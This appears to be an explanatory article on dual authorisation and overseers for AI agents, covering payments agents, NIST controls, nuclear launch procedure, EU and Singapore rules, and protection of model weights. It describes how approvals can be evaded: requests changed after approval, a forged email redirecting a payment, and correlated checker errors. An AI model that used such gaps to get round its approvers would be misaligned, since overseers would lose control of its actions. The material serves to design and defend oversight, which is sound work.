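# Dual authorisation and overseers for high-risk AI deployments

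## What a second authoriser or overseer does

Dual authorisation requires two parties to agree separately before an action can go ahead. It is also called the two-person rule, the four-eyes principle or maker-checker, depending on the trade. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons, banks to money transfers, and companies with large computer systems to commands that could destroy data. Oversight is looser: somebody of higher rank or from outside watches the work and may have power to stop it. Both matter for artificial intelligence because AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf as well as answer questions, can pay invoices, change software and delete records faster than any employee could follow.

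The operator is the AI agent, or the person or company running it, that proposes or carries out an action. A second authoriser must agree before the action can go ahead. An overseer is someone senior to the operator or from outside who watches the operator, sometimes with power to refuse, halt or report. For example, a company might use an AI agent to pay suppliers' invoices. A clerk who must approve each payment before the bank sends it is a second authoriser. A finance director who follows the day's payments as they go out and can freeze the account is an overseer. The same roles exist for whole activities. For instance, an outside expert who watches an AI company train a new model oversees the training run.

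A veto is the power to stop an action before it takes effect. Every second authoriser has one, because the action cannot proceed without their agreement, but an overseer may not. Even when both have a veto, silence has opposite effects. A payment that needs a clerk's approval waits until the clerk answers, while one that a director can only block goes through if the director does not notice it. Monitoring means watching the operator's actions, live or in records, and does not by itself include a veto. The roles can also fail in different ways, since two authorisers can collude by agreeing to do the wrong thing, while an overseer can be captured, which means they come to serve the interests of the party they oversee.

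### Where the rule comes from

Nuclear weapons handling has an especially strict version of the rule, and an anecdote from the Kennedy years illustrates its absence. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, reported that an aircraft stood ready on a German airfield with working nuclear weapons aboard. The only evidence of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry explained that he would shoot the pilot if he took off without permission, which made the sentry an overseer with a crude veto, but nobody was checking him.

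The U.S. Air Force (2020), in its instruction on nuclear surety (the safety and security of the weapons), makes the "two-person concept" central to protecting against tampering. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical component, and the areas where this applies are called "no-lone zones". A team has at least two people, each of whom must hold a certificate of personal reliability, know the safety requirements of the task, have finished the training, and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act". Team members must also take immediate steps to stop the act and then report it. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, even if they did nothing. The most familiar application is the missile launch crew, in which two officers must each turn a key.

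The Air Force claimed less for the rule in 2020 than in 2013. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) stated the purpose as making sure that a lone individual "cannot perform" a wrong act. The purpose stated in 2020 is to "minimize and detect" opportunities for one. The newer wording better matches what two people can do. Both versions allow a team member to be briefly out of sight where constant observation is unsafe or physically impossible.

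Banks use dual authorisation mainly to guard against fraud and costly mistakes. Under maker-checker, one employee (the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) confirms it. Regulators also include the idea in their rules on internal control. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (2): Internal Control Framework* requires checks and balances, which it describes as the "four-eyes" principle, and lists segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures under that heading.

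Segregation of duties, usually called separation of duties in computing, is the broadest item on that list. It divides a process into steps and gives the steps to different people, so that whoever orders the goods does not also approve the invoice. Dual authorisation puts two people on a single step. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces the standard American text on separation of duties, which adds that the staff who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit functions. This matters for oversight because otherwise the people who grant access could also control the record of who used it.

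Saltzer and Schroeder generalised the idea for computing in 1975 as "separation of privilege". They argued that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, because an organisation can keep the keys apart and make different parties responsible for them. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. They credited Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that this applied to computers, and cited bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as existing examples.

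Dual authorisation is now a standard control, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it in its catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. An organisation picks the commands or other actions it considers dangerous, and the system executes them only if two authorised people approve. NIST presents the measure as a defence against insiders and advises organisations to consider rotating the duty so that the same pair has less time to start colluding. Multi-party authorisation is the same mechanism with an adjustable number of approvers. Amazon Web Services, for instance, lets a customer name a team of approvers and set how many must agree before a protected operation runs.

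### Four choices in every design

The designer has to decide whether the second party approves actions beforehand or watches and intervenes. Official usage does not clearly separate the two roles. NIST's catalogue treats "two-person control" as another name for dual authorisation, which concerns approvals, but NIST's glossary entry *two-person control* defines the phrase as "continuous surveillance and control of material" by at least two people. U.S. Air Force doctrine distinguishes the roles more clearly. It classes the two-person concept as a way of monitoring personnel and lists it separately from permissive action links, the code locks that prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon before an authorised code arrives.

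Requiring approval beforehand tends to fail more safely than relying on an overseer to watch for problems. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a system refuse by default and permit only on stated conditions, because a mistake in such a system tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which somebody soon notices. A mistake in a system that permits by default tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Watching also depends on records that the operator cannot alter. Saltzer and Schroeder compared replacing elaborate prevention with reliable detection to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where the thief gets the papers but the owner sees the damage. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, since a clever attacker can undo logical damage and the internal record of it.

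Approval takes time, which is sometimes short. NIST cautions organisations to weigh the risk of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response, and separately describes an override, recorded for audit, for threats to human life or critical operations. The Air Force allows departures from the two-person concept in a real emergency, which does not include war exercises. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a check on every access, and told designers to be sceptical of proposals that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check. The same scepticism applies to the everyday temptation to save time by letting one approval cover many actions, for example with a button that lets a payments agent repeat "payments like this one" for the rest of the day.

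The second person can be the operator's equal or superior. If two authorisers are equals, neither can proceed without the other. They qualify by competence rather than rank. The U.S. Air Force requires members of a two-person team to be reliable, trained and able to spot a wrong act, but does not require one to outrank the other. It also forbids pairing two people who both have only interim certification, so at least one member must be fully certified. An overseer of higher rank can refuse an action, as an equal can, but can also suspend the operator or change the operator's instructions. However, the superior may know less about the task. A finance director can freeze an account but may not recognise a forged supplier as quickly as the clerk who deals with suppliers daily.

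The other party may sit inside the operator's organisation or outside it. An insider knows the systems and is available at once, but has the same employer as the operator and so may share an interest in the action going ahead. An outsider has less of that interest but usually has less access too. NIST's controls on authorising whole systems list joint authorisation within one organisation and between organisations as separate options. In 1963 Canada agreed to a joint arrangement between states when it accepted American nuclear warheads on its soil under dual-key control. The US Air Force also allows foreign nationals on two-person teams at allied bases if the host nation runs an equivalent programme for vetting their reliability. Independence also depends on a person's role. The guards who control entry to a no-lone zone may not form a two-person team with somebody inside it, even when they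 all serve in the same unit.

The second authoriser or overseer may be a human or a machine. Saltzer and Schroeder expected the two keys to go to "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", which allows for software. NIST's text on dual authorisation mentions only individuals. The reason appears in its control *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, which covers changes to a system. The two people must have the skill and expertise to judge whether the proposed change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and they are accountable for the change. An AI system might eventually have the expertise, but accountability is harder to transfer. Air Force personnel who ignore the two-person concept commit an offence under military law. No comparable sanction exists for a program, so responsibility falls on whoever chose and configured it.

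### Whether the AI counts as one of the two

When a company says that two parties approve every payment by its AI agent, either one or two people may be reviewing each payment, depending on whether the agent counts as one of the parties. Older dual-authorisation rules already differ on whether to count the proposer. Maker-checker does, so it requires only one other person, while some systems require two approvals after the request arrives. Under maker-checker, a payment proposed by a human therefore involves two people, but a payment proposed by an AI agent is reviewed by only one.

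On the simplest reading of dual authorisation, the AI agent is one party and a single person is the other. This provides a check on the agent's errors, because the person can refuse, but much less protection against the person. Suppose an employee tells the agent to pay a friend's company, the agent draws up the payment, and the same employee approves it. NIST describes the active parties in a computer system as users "or processes acting on behalf of users". On that description, the agent was acting for the employee, so the payment has had only one authoriser. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly distinguished preventing mistakes from providing protection, because a safeguard that people can bypass may be very useful against mistakes but have little value against someone who intends to get past it.

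A stricter design requires two people in addition to the AI, which does not count towards the pair. The Air Force has a similar rule for visitors who are not qualified to serve on a two-person team. They may enter a no-lone zone to do a specific job, but they do not count towards the team, and a full team must escort them. Its members must be able to recognise a wrong act. The EU's AI Act similarly requires two people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications. This design requires a second person's time on every action.

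The third arrangement is the AI plus another AI, with no person involved in the approval. It fits Saltzer and Schroeder's wording but conflicts with NIST's. Its value depends on how separate the two systems are. If both run on the same model, they may make correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If one employee can change the settings of both, that employee controls both approvals.

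The number of parties a rule should require depends on the failure it has to guard against. If the concern is a faulty agent, one competent person who did not write its instructions may be enough. If the concern also includes a dishonest or careless employee, the rule must require a second person, or at least a second system outside that employee's control. The agent's own request does not count as a check in either case.

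### A payments agent in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that the company's payments agent makes 10,000 payment requests, of which 100 (1%) would do harm, for example because the invoice is forged or the account number is wrong. One human checker reviews every request. The checker approves 20% of the harmful requests (the miss rate) and rejects 5% of the harmless ones (the false refusal rate).

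| Requests | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| All | 9,425 | 575 | 10,000 |

The checker reduces the number of harmful payments that go out from 100 to 20, and the harmful share of the money requests that reach the bank from 1% to about 0.2%. The company pays for 10,000 reviews and holds up 495 harmless payments. About six of every seven refusals are mistaken, even though the checker is right about 95% of the harmless requests, because harmless requests are so much more common. Any feedback the checker gets on refusals will therefore be mostly about errors. This ratio gets worse as harm becomes rarer. If only 0.1% of the requests were harmful, the same checker would stop 8 of them and refuse about 500 harmless ones.

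The counts leave out the size of each payment, and one of the 20 that the checker missed could be larger than the 80 stopped payments combined. They also hold only if the checker is as careful with the ten-thousandth request as with the first, which is unlikely for any person.

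## Which AI actions need a second party

A second check is worth adding when the harm it prevents outweighs the extra work and wrongful refusals it causes. In the payments example, one human checker lets through 20 harmful payments out of 10,000 requests. A second checker would stop some of those 20, but would also have to read thousands of harmless requests and would wrongly refuse some of them.

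### The cost-benefit rule

For a single request, the second check pays when:

p × L × c > r + (f × F) + d

On the left, p is the chance that the request is harmful and has passed the first check, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and c is the share of such requests that the second check catches. On the right, r is the cost of a review, f is the false refusal rate, F is the cost of each false refusal, and d is the cost of delay.

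In the example, p is 0.2%. Suppose the second checker catches 80% of the harmful payments that got past the first, so the check stops a harmful payment in 0.16% of cases. Each review costs $40 in staff time. The checker also refuses 5% of harmless requests, and each mistaken refusal costs $500 in late fees and calls to the supplier, which adds $25 per request. If delay costs nothing else, the check costs $65 per request. It is worth its cost when the average loss from a harmful payment is above $65 ÷ 0.0016, or about $41,000.

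The first checker is much easier to justify, because 1% of the requests that person reviews are harmful, compared with 0.2% of those that reach the second. At the same costs, the first check pays for itself when the loss from a harmful request is above about $8,100. Each further check costs as much but has fewer harmful requests left to find. The 80% catch rate is also optimistic for the second checker, who may make the same mistakes as the first, including falling for the same forgeries. If the second checker catches only 40% of what the first missed, the break-even loss doubles to about $81,000.

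The company could send only payments above $41,000 to the second checker. This assumes that a harmful payment loses its full amount and that large payments are as likely to be harmful as small ones. A forger who learns the threshold will send invoices for $40,000. Ten payments of $9,000 to the same supplier would also escape the second check, although they total $90,000. A daily limit per supplier would catch those, but not ten payments to ten accounts that one forger controls. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named limits on the combined effect of many actions as one of the field's two main unsolved problems.

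Review can cost more than running the AI. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites figures from the consultancy McKinsey showing that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, while the AI model's processing made up 20–25%. These figures cover one agent at one bank, and Pan expects them to differ elsewhere. Pan wants banks to collect evidence on where reviewers catch serious problems, where they change the proposed action, and where they only add delay. Without such evidence, a company has to guess the value of c.

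### What the rule leaves out

For rare disasters, nobody knows p, but it can still be useful to work out how small p must be before the check costs more than it saves. Suppose an agent can delete a company's customer records, and a wrongful deletion would cost $50 million. With the same $65 cost and 80% catch rate, the second check pays for itself if p is above about 1 in 600,000. To be 95% confident that p is lower than that, the company would need to see roughly 1.8 million such deletions without an error. No company has that much experience, so this one should add the check even though it cannot estimate p.

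The rule also treats all losses as if they averaged out. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected cost as a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000, namely $10,000. A company can absorb the smaller loss many times, but the larger one would bankrupt most companies the first time. Deaths are even harder to put into the formula. For actions that could cause losses this large or kill people, it makes more sense to require two parties every time, as the armed forces do for nuclear weapons, than to recalculate for each request.

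The catch rate omits some benefits of review. An employee who knows that a colleague will examine every payment may never attempt a fraud, so the check prevents a loss without catching anything. Pan adds that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. The case for review also depends on whose losses L includes. A company that uses an AI agent to decide on loans loses little by wrongly refusing an applicant, but the applicant may lose a house. If L includes only the company's losses, the company will review too few loan decisions.

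### Sorting actions by risk

Nobody can do this calculation for every step of an agent that takes thousands of steps a day, so designers sort actions into tiers in advance. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses three tiers, based on impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, takes medium-risk actions while keeping a person informed, and needs a person's explicit approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. AWS advises customers to enforce the tiers at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so that the check happens before the action. The guidance recommends AWS's own products and includes no measurements of how well the tiers work.

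Other organisations have drawn up similar lists. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wants human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent and cases that users have specified. OpenAI required users of its Operator agent to confirm actions with real-world consequences and to supervise the agent actively on sensitive sites such as email. The agent declined some high-risk tasks.

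For the payments agent, the tiers might look like this:

| Action | If it is a mistake | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment from an invoice | Staff discard the draft | Nobody |
| Schedule $300 to a known supplier for tomorrow | A clerk can cancel it today | Nobody, but the agent informs a clerk |
| Pay $5,000 to a new supplier | The bank may not recover the money | One person |
| Change the largest supplier's bank details | Every later payment goes to the wrong account | Two people |

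Changing the bank details belongs in the strictest tier because of the payments that will follow, even though the change itself moves no money and anyone with access can undo it in seconds. The company therefore has to judge whether it can reverse the effects of an action, which may be much harder than reversing the action itself.

Some researchers treat reversibility as one of several factors in deciding how cautious a system should be, and they seem right that a small enough loss can outweigh the fact that nobody can undo it. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that reversibility should be the main basis for the decision, because it determines whether any remedy exists once something has gone wrong. But a tier system that ignored the size of the loss would send far too much to reviewers. Nobody can unsend a routine email, yet few companies would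 want a person to approve every one. Even actions that change nothing may be irreversible, since, as Bhatia and Neuman observe, no protocol can undo an inappropriate reading of an email.

Actions are harder to sort by uncertainty. Bhatia and Neuman distinguish whether an action is permitted from whether the user wanted it, which designers often treat as one question. Software can definitively check whether a payment is within budget and goes to a permitted supplier. It can only estimate whether the user wanted the payment, even afterwards, because nobody can observe what the user had in mind, and a user who does not complain may just be tolerating the result. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want systems to report the two answers separately and to require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. They admit that nobody knows how to set the required level properly. If it is too low,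 the agent does things the user did not want, and if it is too high, the agent asks so often that people approve out of habit.

A company can sometimes move an action down a tier by making it easier to undo. If the agent's payments wait in a queue for a day, a clerk can cancel a bad one, and approval beforehand matters less. Bhatia and Neuman warn that easy remedies may tempt developers to let agents guess more often, though they present this as a hypothesis and have not measured it. They suggest recording every reversal against the agent that caused it. That record might also justify relaxing approvals for an agent that has proved reliable, although a thousand correct payments of $300 are weak evidence that it will handle a payment of $300,000 correctly.

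Sorting actions works best when the check happens at the moment of each action. Surapani and colleagues argue against granting an agent broad trust at the start of a task, because it may take many steps between the user's request and its final action, such as reading documents, revising its plan or passing work to other agents.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for all high-risk AI systems, in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context of use. It requires a second person for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage against a database. Under paragraph 5, an organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*).

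The Act's explanatory text bases the requirement on the serious consequences of a wrong match for the person concerned. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may operate the system. The system's automatic logs can be enough to record their separate verifications, and the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. Two colleagues could therefore satisfy the rule by each looking at the match and clicking a button, though how much the second check adds depends on how carefully that person looks.

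Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement only if EU or national law deems it disproportionate. A wrong match in these uses can lead to arrest or deportation, so the cost-benefit rule would usually favour a second check. The best argument for an exemption is that a second check causes delay, for example when police have seconds to decide whether to stop a suspect who is about to board a train. That argument does not apply to asylum decisions, which take weeks or months. Exempt systems must still meet the rest of Article 14, which includes letting the people in charge override or stop them.

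The two-person requirement does not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has taken a broader and less specific approach. Its guidelines on AI risk, issued on 7 October 2026, cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, institutions should apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to their risks. For example, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must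 remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, basic policies are enough when staff use AI to proofread emails or summarise internal meetings, but AI that decides on credit or insurance needs closer scrutiny. Institutions must also consider how much autonomy they have given a system, and they remain accountable for AI that they buy from others.

MAS leaves institutions to decide how best to meet these expectations, so a bank with a payments agent would have to judge whether one approver is enough. The guidelines' requirements on governance and risk assessment apply from 7 October 2027. The controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

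In July 2026 MAS published a more detailed proposal for agents, the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) framework, developed with financial institutions and technology companies. Fintech News Singapore describes it as a way for institutions to authorise an agent's actions, trigger human review and record decisions before the agent acts. It is meant for agents that start payments, submit trading orders or approve credit. However, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so banks have no duty to adopt it.

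### When no reviewer is available

A reviewer may be unavailable when a request for approval arrives. AWS warns that agents may stall indefinitely if a workflow has no time limit. It recommends that an unanswered request go to another reviewer or fall back to a safe default. For a payment, the safe default is usually refusal. For an agent that controls the cooling in a data centre, doing nothing may be more dangerous than acting, so the designer has to choose the default for each type of action.

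If the second authoriser doesn't answer in time, the default should rarely be approval. If a payment goes out automatically after four hours without an answer, the second authoriser has in effect become an overseer. An employee planning a fraud would submit the request on a Friday evening, when an answer is less likely. Passing the request to a substitute is safer, provided the substitute understands it. Bhatia and Neuman say that nobody has worked out how to explain a decision quickly to a substitute when it has passed through too many agents for one person to follow the whole chain.

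An organisation may let one person go ahead alone when waiting would be expensive. But urgent requests are more likely than average to be fraudulent, because forgers often invent deadlines to keep people from checking. Suppose a $500,000 payment is due tonight, the second checker is unreachable, and missing the deadline would cost $2,000. With the earlier figures, including a 0.2% chance of harm, the second check would prevent an expected loss of $800, which is less than the cost of waiting. If the chance of harm is 2% because the request is urgent, the check is worth $8,000 and the company should wait.

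An operator should not be able to use an emergency bypass just by declaring an emergency. The organisation should decide in advance which actions qualify and who may take them. Somebody else should hear of each use immediately and review it afterwards, using a record that the person who acted cannot alter. If people use the bypass every week, the organisation either has too few reviewers or requires approval for too many actions.

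### Users stranded by a halted task

Refusing an action can cause harm when a task is half finished. Bhatia and Neuman give the example of a user who asks an AI assistant to secure a rental flat. The assistant is allowed to pay a holding deposit and to send only the required documents. It pays the deposit, which the user forfeits if the application is not completed. The letting agency's AI agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification, which is more than the user agreed to share. A security monitor detects the violation and ends the process. The user's data is safe, but the user loses the deposit and gets only a generic error message.

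A person in the same position could have negotiated, complained to a manager or handed over the extra documents to save the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to counting the halt as a success. In the cost-benefit rule, the cost of a false refusal, F, depends on when the refusal comes. Before the deposit is paid, the user might lose an hour. Afterwards, the user loses the deposit and perhaps the flat, even if the refusal was correct.

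Bhatia and Neuman propose that every permission with a real-world effect should carry instructions for undoing that effect. If the task later fails, the agent handling it can then release a reserved sum or cancel a pending charge, even if that agent belongs to another company and never saw the original plan. For losses that can't be reversed, such as a forfeited deposit, they want the system to ask the user before it halts, with a short summary of what it has completed and undone, what is pending, and what nobody can undo.

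This gives the decision to the person who bears the loss, but it also gives the letting agency some leverage. A dishonest agency could take a deposit first and demand the bank records afterwards, knowing that many users would give in rather than lose their money. It would be better for the agency to state all its document requirements before the assistant pays anything, and for the user to approve them then. The user should still have a choice if the demands change later, but the system should not present handing over the data as the normal way to finish.

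### Two to start, one to stop

Many designers would require two parties to start a dangerous action but allow either of them to stop it, because a mistaken start may cause permanent damage, while a mistaken stop usually causes only delay. If stopping also needed two people, each could block the other's attempt to prevent harm. If two people each independently notice a serious fault 80% of the time, they will stop the action in 64% of such cases when both must agree, and in 96% when either can stop it alone. Letting either person stop the action also leads to more unnecessary stops. If each person wrongly raises the alarm 5% of the time, again independently, the rate of unnecessary stops rises from 0.25% when both must agree to nearly 10% when either can stop alone.

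The EU's rules on biometric identification fit this pattern. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but Article 14 sets no such condition on using the "stop" button or similar procedure that a high-risk system must have. The procedure must halt the system "in a safe state", and the argument for letting one person stop an action depends on such a state existing. The rental assistant had no safe state to halt in once it had paid the deposit. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave both copies unusable.

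Stopping something can itself be dangerous. Switching off fraud monitoring or cancelling the nightly backup removes a protection, and freezing every customer's account may leave people unable to buy food. One person should be able to stop an action alone if stopping it leaves things safe and the work can be resumed later. Disabling a safeguard, or halting something that other people depend on, should need two people except in an emergency.

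Restarting after a halt should also need two people. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the halt can cancel it immediately, and letting one person order a halt is worth little. The person who ordered the halt should not have to be one of the two, because that would let a single obstinate or dishonest employee block the company's payments indefinitely.

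## Two equal approvers: procedure and arithmetic

Two officers at Delta One, a former missile launch centre that the US National Park Service now looks after, were in charge of ten nuclear-armed Minuteman missiles. Only the president could order a launch, but the order had no effect until both officers acted on it.

### From the order to the launch

According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the procedure began with an alarm and a coded message over the loudspeaker. To authenticate the message, the officers together opened a locked box of codes, and they had to agree on the result before going further. They then took two launch keys from a small red safe, and each officer put one into their own console. The commander read out the codes one by one while the deputy verified and repeated them. Finally, they turned their keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart,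 so one person could not turn both.

The two keys together produced only one "vote" for a launch. A second vote had to come from another launch centre or an airborne command post. The missiles now in service work similarly. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the Air Force, Wiese reports that a launch takes votes from two separate crews, four officers in all.

The voting system also lets other crews override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch. The Air Force calls its ability to launch whenever the president orders it "positive control", and its ability to prevent any other launch "nuclear surety". Requiring every crew to agree would improve surety, but a single crew could then disable the deterrent.

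### What the crew does not check

The officers confirm only that the order is authentic, not that it is wise. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the president alone has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Military advisers can give their opinion, but they must then pass on the order and carry it out. U.S. Air Force missile safety rules let a commander depart from a specific rule in an emergency, but never to fire a weapon before an authenticated order arrives. All these checks concern where the order came from, so four officers with four keys provide no more protection than one against a terrible decision that the president sends correctly.

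Major Harold Hering raised this problem while training for missile duty in the 1970s. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that he asked how a crew member can know that an order is lawful and "comes from a sane president". The Air Force discharged him.

The Air Force's design has a reasonable defence. Two officers in a bunker know much less than the president about whether an attack is under way, and the whole procedure takes them less than five minutes. A crew that debated each order would also make the deterrent less credible. The Air Force therefore screens out people who might launch without an order and, Wiese reports, people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered.

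A company that copies the two-key procedure without noticing that it only verifies authenticity may not get the check on judgement it wanted. Two clerks who each confirm that a payment request really came from the company's AI agent have not established whether the invoice is genuine. To judge the invoice, they need the evidence behind the request, enough time to read it, and the freedom to refuse.

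### The same steps for an AI agent

Suppose the payments agent plans to send $84,000 to a supplier, and company policy requires two people to agree. The agent must first turn its plan into a complete request that states the amount, account number, invoice and date. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a specification by staff of a Chinese security company, requires a complete request, so neither a plan nor a request whose recipient the agent will choose later qualifies for approval.

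The company's software, rather than the agent, should decide whether the request needs approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval features in agent products, notes that Microsoft's Agent Framework supports a policy under which an agent asks for approval when its confidence is low. This helps when the agent suspects a mistake, but an agent that is confident a forged invoice is genuine won't ask for approval.

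The two people then review the request separately. If the second reviewer can see that the first has approved, they may simply agree. Each should also see the original invoice and the supplier's existing record, because an agent that has misread the invoice will repeat the mistake in its summary.

Some products let a reviewer edit a request as well as approve or reject it. The survey cites LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. Editing is convenient when one person is in charge, but it undermines dual authorisation. If the second reviewer corrects the account number on a payment and approves it, only one person has seen the number the bank will use. The edited request should go back to the first reviewer.

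Once both approvers have agreed, the software issues an approval for that exact payment. It can tie the approval to the payment by computing a fingerprint of the request, a short code that changes if anybody alters any detail. Just before the money moves, the software computes the fingerprint again and compares the two. It also checks that the approval has not expired and that nobody has already used it, so that the agent cannot pay the same correct invoice twice.

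The system must mark an approval as used and make the payment in a single step. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could use the same approval at once. Wu and colleagues tested this in a small demonstration program. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use one approval arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. They do not claim that this makes the program ready for real use. The demonstration also can't show that the evidence is true or that the agent has no other route to the bank.

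The last step is to record the exact request, who approved it and when, what evidence they saw, and what the bank did. Wu and colleagues keep the approval separate from the outcome, because a valid approval does not prove that the payment went through. The record should also include refusals, so that a later reviewer can see that somebody has already turned the request down.

### Why an old approval is worthless

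Suppose both reviewers approve the $84,000 payment. An hour later the agent reads an email claiming that the supplier has changed banks, and it updates the account number. If the software attached the approval only to "the March invoice", the money now goes to whoever wrote the email. The reviewers checked the old account carefully, but neither has seen the new one, so each in effect has a 100% miss rate for the payment the bank makes. The old approval may even do harm, because it makes the payment look as if two people had checked it.

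A dishonest employee could do this deliberately by submitting a harmless request and changing it after approval. Under Wu and colleagues' specification, any relevant change makes it a new request that needs a new decision. That is inconvenient for a spelling correction, but software that tries to tell harmless changes from harmful ones is doing part of the reviewers' job without their knowledge.

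An approval can also go out of date when the request stays the same. The supplier may have gone bankrupt, or somebody may have paid the invoice by hand. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a purchasing agent that approves a vendor under a risk threshold the company has already replaced, because it finds the archived policy next to the current one and cannot tell them apart. An expiry time limits this problem only crudely, because the policy may change a minute after the approval. It is better for the software also to check that the policy and documents behind the decision are still current.

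People can still approve actions ahead of time. *ZeroGate* (2026), a proposed design for approving agents' actions, gives the example of a team that finishes a report before its release time. The file, the destination and the account that will publish it are already fixed, so the approval service can review the exact release in advance. At release time, the software only has to confirm that nothing has changed and that the approval is still valid and unused. The payments company could likewise review tomorrow's payments this afternoon.

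### Access to model weights

Model weights are an especially valuable asset for AI companies to protect with dual authorisation. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A stolen copy can't be recalled, so an overseer who notices the theft an hour later is much less useful than a second person who had to approve the copying beforehand.

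Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. ASL-3 is a level of safeguards that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted for its more capable systems. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. With two-party authorisation, a thief who bribes one employee or steals their password still needs a second person to approve access.

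The second person may be careless or deceived, so the company needs other protections. Anthropic also limits the rate at which data can leave its systems. Because weights are very large files, this limit makes copying them slow and gives staff longer to notice. Approval should also be specific, so that permission to load the weights onto a particular server for a test does not allow an engineer to download them.

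### Two independent checkers

In the payments example, one checker misses 20% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones. Call the miss rate a. With a second checker, a harmful payment goes out only if both miss it. If the second checker is equally good and their mistakes are independent, this happens with probability a² = 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so 4 of the 100 harmful payments go out instead of 20.

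Adding a second checker raises the number of harmless payments refused from 495 to about 965, because either checker can refuse a payment. Each approves 95% of harmless payments, so both approve 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. The first checker refuses about 6 harmless payments for every harmful one stopped, while the second adds about 29 such refusals for each further harmful payment stopped.

### Checkers who miss the same things

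Independence is a strong assumption. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if one checker's miss makes the other's no more likely, and 1 if they miss exactly the same requests. The chance that both miss a harmful request is then:

a² + ρa(1 − a)

At ρ = 0.5, the chance that both checkers miss a harmful payment is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, so 12 harmful payments go out. The second checker now catches only 8 of the 20 that the first missed. At that 40% catch rate, a second check pays for itself only when the average loss is above about $81,000. At ρ = 1, the second checker catches nothing. If the wrongful refusals are also correlated at 0.5, they fall from 965 to about 730, which partly offsets the harm from the extra missed payments.

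The checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never communicate. Suppose a third of harmful requests are skilful forgeries, which each checker misses 60% of the time, and the rest are so crude that both checkers always catch them. Each checker then misses 20% of harmful requests overall. If they judge each forgery independently, both miss 36% of the forgeries, so 12% of all harmful requests get through, the same share as at ρ = 0.5. Separating the checkers would not help, because the correlation comes from the forgeries.

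Giving the two checkers different evidence helps more. One can compare the invoice with the order while the other telephones the supplier on a number already on file. The call may expose a forgery that looks perfect on paper. If the two methods have different weaknesses, the correlation between the checkers' errors can fall below zero. In the best case, each checker misses 20 harmful payments but never the same ones, and none go out. AI checkers can also have correlated errors, since researchers have found that different models often make the same mistakes.

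When an order is unwise, launch officers' decisions are perfectly correlated by design, because every officer checks the same code and gets the same answer.

### Checkers who rely on each other

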